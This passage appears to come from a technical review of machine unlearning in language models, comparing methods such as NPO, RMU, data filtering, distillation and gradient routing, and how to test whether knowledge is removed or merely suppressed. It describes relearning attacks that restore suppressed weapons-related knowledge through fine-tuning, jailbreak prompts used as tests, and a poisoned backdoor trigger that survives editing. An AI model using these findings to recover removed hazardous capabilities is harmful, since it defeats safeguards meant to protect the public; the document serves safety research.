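With β = 1, the pressure nearly stops once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. The loss depends only on the answer's probability, so the pressure fades when the model stops producing the answer, even if its weights still store it.

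The pressure can fade even earlier for long answers. A 100-token answer becomes a hundred times less likely if each token becomes only about 4.5% less likely, and a model that has changed so little might still state the fact. A smaller β delays the fading, and a later variant, SimNPO, adjusts for answer length.

Gradient ascent keeps pushing just as hard on answers the model has already stopped giving, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model soon produced gibberish. They proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization (NPO).

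The researchers tested unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They first taught Llama 2 7B Chat about all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. When it had to forget 10% of the authors, only negative preference optimization (NPO) combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed their test for forgetting while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The resulting model gave fluent answers with the wrong details. Direct preference optimization (DPO) with "I don't know" as the preferred answer tended to make the model claim not to know common facts as well.

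The test compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. The unlearned model passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference. Passing is evidence that the model behaves as if it had never learned about those authors, but it is little evidence that the knowledge is gone from its weights.

### RMU scrambles the activations instead

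Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on activations rather than on the probabilities of answers. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes it, RMU trains the model to minimise

L = ‖h_θ(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_ref(x_r)‖²

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, x_f is a text to forget and x_r is a text to retain. The first term pushes the activation for texts to forget towards a vector with a random direction u and a length set by c. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activation for texts to retain close to its original value. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that sets c according to the size of the original activation.

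RMU is therefore designed to stop the model from representing the knowledge, while NPO is designed only to stop the model from expressing it. But under RMU, an earlier layer can learn to detect a targeted subject and scramble the activation, leaving the stored facts intact. Deeb and Roger note that probes recover little from the activations of RMU models, although some prompts can still elicit the knowledge. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the weights no longer hold a fact.

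### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train an unlearned model and check whether the knowledge returns. Training on the forgotten facts themselves may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If accuracy on that fifth rises, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

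They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. The forget sets included dates of twentieth-century events and general-knowledge questions. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, to show that the model had not just learned to avoid one kind of wording.

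They measured success by the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the untouched facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Among unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% for every method.

The measure somewhat overstates the recovery because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model would still have recovered about 81% of its advantage over guessing.

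Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the knowledge about dates. The need to protect other abilities therefore can't explain why the facts survived.

They also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, which left the first half unchanged. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

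The main exception was a set of random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by ordinary fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but for the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a relatively superficial way that further training can easily reverse. They had only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks like TOFU, whose invented facts also come from fine-tuning.

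A low recovery rate doesn't prove deletion either. If training had hidden each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts would not uncover the others.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning, and that the reason is poorly understood. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines whether such training can reverse forgetting. They call forgetting reversible if brief further training brings accuracy on the forget set almost back to its original level, and catastrophic if accuracy also collapses on the retain set. Ideal forgetting is irreversible but not catastrophic.

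Their main experiments used Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, with repeats on five other models of 3 to 14 billion weights. They compared six versions of gradient ascent, NPO and training on random labels, and later added RMU and three newer methods. In the runs below, they applied unlearning to Yi-6B on 100 batches of paper abstracts and program code, one after another, then briefly trained it on the same texts again. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

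| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

At the lower learning rate, relearning restored everything, even after gradient ascent had made the model almost useless. NPO, the closest of these methods to ordinary preference training, was also fully reversible at this rate.

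Relearned models often did better on the forget set than the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning reorganises the model's representations in a helpful way. A simpler explanation is that relearning trained the model further on the same texts used in the test.

That practice also makes the table weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, so the results with other training data matter more. After another gradient ascent run had reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero, the researchers trained the model on an equal amount of text from different sources:

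| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | Forgotten texts | Retained texts | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated texts restored most of the model's accuracy on the forgotten abstracts, though those texts can't have taught it what the abstracts said. But a model that knew English and the conventions of scientific writing would predict much of the abstracts' wording correctly without ever having seen them. Gradient ascent had destroyed that general ability too, so part of the recovery must be its return. Deeb and Roger's tests on separate facts don't have this problem and are better evidence that specific knowledge survived.

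The same model also shows that testing only with prompts can be misleading. Rewording the input, adding a standard jailbreak prompt, showing the model five examples from the forget set, and rounding its weights to four bits all left accuracy at or below 0.03%. Accuracy recovered only after further training.

### When knowledge did not return

At the higher learning rate, relearning could not repair the damage from gradient ascent, but the model had lost nearly everything, including all of its ability to solve grade-school mathematics problems. NPO did less harm, and part of its effect on the forget set remained after relearning. However, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 39.6% to 1.0% and did not recover, and accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 73.1% to 62.2%, then to 51.8% after relearning.

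RMU came closer to selective forgetting. At the same high learning rate, accuracy after relearning was 45.5% on the forget set, 33 points below the original model, and 56.8% on the retain set, 9 points below.

Xu and colleagues say one method seems to cause irreversible forgetting without catastrophic damage. It combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set and changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated texts raised it only to 31.5%. The method gave similar results on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B.

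The claim needs two qualifications. First, accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, a substantial loss, though not a collapse. Second, the researchers did not retrain these models on any of the forgotten texts, even though retraining on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. Retraining on unrelated text restored far more after gradient ascent than after this method, so this method probably changed the model more deeply, but the test was not strict enough to establish deletion.

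Other methods slow relearning without preventing it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) proposes one such method. In Llama 2 on TOFU, it resisted relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO and training on "I don't know" answers, but it still fell short of a model retrained without the forget set. Slower relearning may mean only that the information was scaled down, as in Li and colleagues' small networks.

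Xu and colleagues also looked for a way to detect irreversible forgetting before any relearning. They measured how far each layer's average activation had moved along its two main directions of variation. After gradient ascent at the two learning rates, accuracy on the forget set was 9% and 0%, so both models looked broken, but the average movement was about 12 in the model that later recovered and 133 in the one that did not. The measure is therefore useful for predicting recovery, but it may reflect general damage more than lost knowledge, since movement on the retain set followed the same pattern.

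### Measuring how deep unlearning goes

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress sensitive outputs while the hidden representations keep the knowledge. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) developed a way to test this without further training. It uses three versions of a model: a full model trained on all the data, a model retrained without the forget set, and the unlearned model.

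They first run the retrained model on a question and its answer, and copy its activations at one layer into the full model, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. The answer's average log-probability per token falls by some amount, Δ_ret, because the retrained model's activations lack the fact. They then do the same with the unlearned model's activations and record the fall, Δ_unl. The layer's erasure ratio is

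Δ_unl / Δ_ret

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If the unlearned model's activations still carry the fact, the full model can read it from them, and the ratio is close to 0. If they lack it as completely as the retrained model's do, the ratio is 1. The final score averages the ratios over all layers where Δ_ret exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ_ret.

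In one example, a DPO model had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, "historical fiction". At layer 13, Δ_ret was 1.299 and Δ_unl was 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21, so most of the information was still there. A simpler method, which decodes each layer's activations directly into words, gave 0.80 and would have suggested that the fact was nearly gone. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning can rotate the activations so that direct decoding fails, even though the full model's later layers can still interpret them.

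They applied the score to 150 unlearned versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, made with eight methods on TOFU. A score of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the forgotten facts from models that had not. The table gives the score for each method at the settings that did best on conventional tests:

| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions | 0.87 |
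| AltPO, which trains a model to prefer plausible alternative answers | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.52 |
| SFT on "I don't know" | 0.25 |

Only two methods passed the threshold. One of them, UNDIAL, did very badly on tests of whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forgotten data, so a high depth score isn't enough for privacy. A method's settings matter about as much as the choice of method. Raising NPO's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased its score to about 0.82.

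The two methods that teach a model to say "I don't know", SFT and DPO, are directly relevant to refusal training. SFT left most of the information in the activations and DPO left much less, the reverse of the pattern in Li and colleagues' small networks. This may be because DPO here explicitly lowers the probability of the true answer, whereas SFT only raises the probability of a replacement. SFT's effect also depended on the type of question. In one SFT model, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other facts.

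The score measures what information the activations contain when the model processes a question about the forgotten material, not whether the weights still store the fact. RMU is designed to scramble those activations, so its score of 0.67 is compatible with Deeb and Roger's finding that most of the knowledge comes back. The facts in this study were all invented and learned by fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

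Lee, Kim and Jo also compared relearning in unlearned models with first-time learning in the retrained model. After one pass through the forget set, the unlearned models' answers had improved far more than the retrained model's. The retrained model is a proper baseline for relearning speed, so the larger improvement indicates that the unlearned models had kept something useful.

### Why suppression can be easier than deletion

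Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the question in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features must share space. In the main setting, features A and B point in opposite directions along the same line. Removing that line from the representation removes B but also more than doubles the error on A. Training the network to keep B's output near zero leaves A's error unchanged. If knowledge in language models overlaps in a similar way, training that protects other abilities may be more likely to suppress a fact than to remove it.

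The output for B is ReLU(u·h + b), where h is the compressed representation, u is a vector of weights and b is the bias, a single number. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so with the compression fixed, training could keep the output for B at zero by lowering b enough. Restoring b to its old value partly reversed this. The probability that the network scored an input with B higher than one without it rose from 50.5%, about chance, to 81.5%.

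A larger output alone would not have shown recovery. When the researchers instead made negative values positive, the output for B increased but responded more strongly to A than to B. Relearning tests on language models face a similar risk, because a model can become more willing to answer without being right more often.

The information survived in this first experiment partly because the researchers had fixed the compression. When they let the compression change during suppression, B's contribution to the representation shrank to about 1% of its original size, and restoring the bias no longer helped.

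Most of that shrinkage came from training the other outputs. When the researchers started from the suppressed network and trained only the 15 remaining outputs, B's contribution again fell to about 1%. It stayed at full size when they left B out of the inputs, and fell only to 88% when they trained B's output alone. B was unrelated to the other features, so in the shared space it acted as noise that made them harder to reconstruct. Training to preserve other abilities can therefore help remove unwanted information, but in this network it did so only when B appeared in the inputs.

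Even then, B had not disappeared completely. A linear probe could barely detect it, but a more flexible classifier ranked inputs with B above inputs without it 72% of the time. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced this to chance. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on larger networks that classify images. Each network had to forget one class, such as birds. They identified the features most closely tied to that class, then pushed the unlearned network's activations for those features towards the original network's values. Accuracy on the forgotten class rose from near zero to over 80% in at least one layer with most methods, but stayed at zero with a method that resets layers and retrains them.

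Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class. However, their intervention brings in information from the original network and amplifies the difference tenfold, so it may restore the class even where the unlearned network had lost it. It also restored the class from 0% to over 95% in networks they had retrained without any images of it. They attribute this to features left over from pretraining. That is plausible, since the pretraining covered a very wide range of images, but the experiment can't separate those features from the ones the intervention supplied. It is also unclear whether the method that resets layers deletes the class, because the new layers may be unable to use a feature that earlier layers still represent.

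## What it takes to show that a capability is gone

A developer who says that a model has lost a capability might mean only that it no longer gives certain answers, or might mean that the model is just as it would have been without the relevant training data. The table lists five possible claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Supporting test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
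| The model doesn't say it | Ordinary questions | Other wordings, other languages and repeated attempts |
| It doesn't say it under varied prompting | Rewordings, jailbreaks, examples in the prompt, prompts found by an algorithm | Whether a small change to the weights would bring it back |
| It doesn't represent it | Probes and patching at every layer | Facts that remain in the weights but don't reach the activations |
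| It relearns it no faster than a model that never had it | The same further training for both models | Other training data, and general damage that slows all learning |
| It matches a model retrained without the data | Comparison with retrained models, or a proof | Whether the retrained model has the capability too |

### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

Even the weakest claim needs a careful test. WMDP-Bio, a widely used test of weapons-related biology knowledge, has four options per question. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so a model could do fairly well without the knowledge. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives.

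More varied prompts make a test stricter, but no number of them can prove that the information is gone. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove this by construction. Let f be the original model and g any model with the desired outputs, such as one retrained without the data. Now build a network whose last hidden layer contains the features of both, h_g and h_f, and whose output is

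W_g h_g(x) + 0 · h_f(x) = g(x)

This network gives the same outputs as g for every input, so the two get the same score on any test that uses only outputs. Yet a linear probe can recover everything from this network that it could recover from f.

The proof shows that such a network can exist, not that unlearning methods usually produce one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe a similar case in practice, in which poisoned training images had taught an image classifier to give an attacker's chosen label whenever an image contained a certain trigger. Editing one layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but earlier layers still represented the trigger, and one to ten training steps restored the attack. A relearning test also ends by scoring outputs, but it changes the weights first, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

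### What to compare a probe with

Probes can detect information in a model's internal representations that its outputs don't reveal. Even a model that never saw the deleted data can score above zero on a probe. For example, a classifier that has never seen birds may still represent them as a distinct group because they resemble other animals it knows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore train several models without the deleted data and compare the unlearned model's probe score with those models' scores at every layer. A much higher score suggests that the unlearned model still contains hidden information, and a much lower one suggests that the unlearning method removed more than retraining would have.

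In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text from which they had filtered medical content. Probes distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in these models as in models trained on unfiltered text, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models mainly separated familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Detecting a subject with a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model knows facts about it.

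A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects, since the probe succeeds in the constructed network above on features that have no effect on the output. As the results for RMU showed, a probe can fail even when the weights still contain the facts.

### Why relearning needs a never-trained control

Relearning speed means little without a comparison. The made-up accuracies below illustrate this. Both models answer four-option questions and receive the same training on the forgotten subject.

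| Training steps | Unlearned model | Model that never had the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 55% | 28% |
| 100 | 68% | 45% |
| 500 | 70% | 69% |

The difference at 20 steps suggests that the unlearned model had kept something useful. If the control had also reached 55% after 20 steps, the subject could simply be one that any model learns quickly, and the test would give no evidence that anything had survived. A researcher who looked only at the scores after 500 steps would miss the difference.

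Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a gap like this in real models. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs in both languages until their outputs nearly matched. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. A randomly initialised network that had imitated the same outputs learned about as slowly as the control. They found similar results in arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

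The result also depends on the settings used for further training, because a poor learning rate can make any model look resistant to relearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried several rates and reported the fastest recovery. *DETER* (2026) reports that stronger fine-tuning settings can greatly reduce the resistance earlier studies reported. Slow relearning can also come from general damage to the model or from a signal that has become small, as in Li and colleagues' artificial worlds, so a good control should match the unlearned model in general ability.

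### What matching a retrained model would prove

Retraining gives slightly different weights each time, so the strongest claim compares distributions of models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the usual definition as

Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

where Dist is a chosen measure of the difference between the two distributions and τ is the largest difference allowed. The measure can compare weights or behaviour, and the Korean experiment shows that matching behaviour is much the weaker standard.

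Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that two models with the same outputs but different features can disagree after a single gradient step on their final layers. They also show that matching a retrained model may require learning something new. In their example, an easy shortcut predicts the label throughout the data, while a more complex pattern predicts it in most of the data but is reversed in a small group. The pattern's contributions cancel, so the original model learns the shortcut. A model retrained without the small group learns the complex pattern instead, a feature that removal alone could not produce in the original model.

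They then tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers, deleting 20% of the training data. They froze each model except for a new output layer, which they trained to recognise flowers. The retrained model reached 90% accuracy, and the unlearned models reached between 75% and 90%. Unlearned models that lacked more of the retrained model's features tended to do worse.

A model can also perfectly match one retrained without certain data, so that none of that data's influence remains, and still have the unwanted capability. In the backdoor study, the researchers assumed that the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images. Retraining without those images left the attack working 76% to 100% of the time, because the model learned the trigger from the other 90%.

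### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to keep a model from having some knowledge is never to teach it that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their two-stage filter first searches each document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents pass this search, and a small classifier checks the others. The filtering took 0.83% of the computation used for training. A stricter version removes every document flagged in the first stage, about 8% of the pretraining data by document count.

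The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about the filtered subjects, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring back the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations for harmful text.

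However, a model can use information that it doesn't store. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless document can contain a few medical sentences. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. They also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until the models caught up with the unfiltered one. This took 13 times as many tokens after the most thorough token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5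 times as many after document filtering. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, so the protection may weaken as models grow, even though filtering initially has a greater effect on larger models.

The same study shows that a model doesn't need to know a subject to refuse questions about it, so a refusal isn't evidence that the model has the answer. After refusal training, the model with the most thorough token filtering refused medical questions roughly twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary requests.

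*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several unknowns. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filters. They might also develop dangerous abilities from harmless text. And filtering may not suit skills such as hacking, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

### Distilling a suppressed model into a fresh network

Filtering training data can't remove a capability from a model that has already been trained, so Lee, Foote and colleagues use distillation instead. They suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a randomly initialised network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new network doesn't inherit the weights that hold the hidden ability. In some cases it relearned the capability almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

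Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

θ stands for the weights, N is random noise and β sets its strength. The weights don't change when α is 0, and the network starts from random weights when α and β are both 1. A larger α increases resistance to relearning but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

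UNDO worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, an existing model. It made weapons-related knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models as the teacher for Zephyr-7B, which has already been trained on ordinary text. The Korean experiment is a reason for caution, because a student that once had the knowledge can keep it while imitating a teacher that lacks it. The paper fine-tunes the student on grade-school mathematics to see whether the forgetting lasts, which is a milder test than training on the forgotten subject.

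### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also decide during training where a model will store some knowledge, and later delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this by blocking selected weight updates, depending on the training example. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called SGTM and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Training then followed three rules:

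1. Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved weights.
2. For some of the other articles, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
3. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The method can tolerate mislabelled text better than filtering can, because once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text about that subject tends to update those weights too. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from about one million.

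The biology model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU needed 50, and two models trained on filtered data needed 325 and 350. Those two are close to controls that were never trained on the removed material, so the result is good evidence that the capability is absent, at least in models of this size. Shilov and colleagues estimate that training this way takes about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. They measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't be meaningfully tested for dangerous capabilities.

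Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, extend the idea to finished models. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. REX compares how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous text and for general text, and copies the experts whose use rises most for hazardous text. It trains only the copies on hazardous text, and trains the originals on general text with the copies switched off. It then removes the copies and applies a light form of RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains in the original experts and in other weights, such as those for attention.

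In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 32.4% after experts were removed and rose to 42.8% after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. With RMU alone, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But in the REX procedure, the developer puts the removed experts back for this fine-tuning and takes them out again before release. The result therefore applies to the developer's own later training and doesn't show what would happen if an outsider fine-tuned the public model on hazardous text.

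### What developers may claim

If a company hosts a model and users can only send it prompts, suppressing a capability can be enough, and preference training that teaches refusals may do that. The company can claim that the model didn't reveal the information under the kinds of prompts it tested. If customers can also fine-tune the model, the company needs relearning tests too.

Anyone who downloads released weights can train them further, so a low score under prompting is weak evidence of what the model could soon do. A developer who claims that such a model lacks a capability should compare it with a control model that was never trained on that capability. The developer should also report which data, learning rates and numbers of steps they tried in further training.

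A request to delete particular data is different, because it may require removing the data's influence even if the model never repeats the data. Yoon and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and should keep it for this case. They would classify NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and DPO with "I don't know" answers as refusal training. Suppose a company trained a model on another company's worked solutions without permission. If the model stopped reproducing those solutions but kept the mathematical skill it gained from them, their influence would remain.

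They accept that it is often enough for a model not to answer when the aim is only to control its outputs. They answer the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a large model for comparison by saying that researchers should name the best available substitute or make a weaker claim. They would also accept "unlearning" as a broad term if each use came with a clear guarantee.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, share the concern but divide the terms differently. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, which Yoon and colleagues call machine unlearning. They keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples nobody listed. The standard for untraining is a model retrained without the listed examples, and the standard for unlearning is a model retrained without any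 example of the concept. If a model would have learned the same thing from other data, untraining may change almost nothing, while unlearning may require a large change. Triantafillou and colleagues add that their definition doesn't cover some general abilities, because these have no clear set of examples to leave out.

Someone who asks for deletion may also want evidence that it happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that providers measure

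G = average over answer tokens of [log p_before − log p_after]

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give each token. They call a method auditable if G clearly separates the deleted data from the data the model should keep. None of the eleven methods they tested was auditable while also forgetting well, keeping other abilities and hiding from outsiders which data had been deleted.

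To fix this, they first train the model to increase G on the deleted data where the gap is too small. Then, when a user asks a question, the original model drafts an answer and the system rejects drafts with a high G. The method improved most scores, but those improvements are weak evidence of deletion. G depends only on outputs, so the proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues applies to it, and the deployed system still relies on a model that learned from the deleted data.

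Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that exact deletion is possible for a much simpler kind of model. It turns each input into a list of fixed features φ and computes its output weights from the labels y by the formula

W = (Σ φφᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ φyᵀ

where λ is a constant and I is the identity matrix. To delete a record, the provider subtracts its terms from both sums and solves the equation again. The result matched full retraining in all 2,400 requests they tested, apart from rounding errors. But with hand-designed features, the model classified only 49% of images correctly on a standard test. With features from a large pretrained network it reached 98%, but the guarantee then didn't cover that network's own training data.

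Even exact deletion doesn't hide who requested it. An attacker who compared the models from before and after a deletion could rank a deleted record as more likely to have been removed than another record 89% to 98% of the time.
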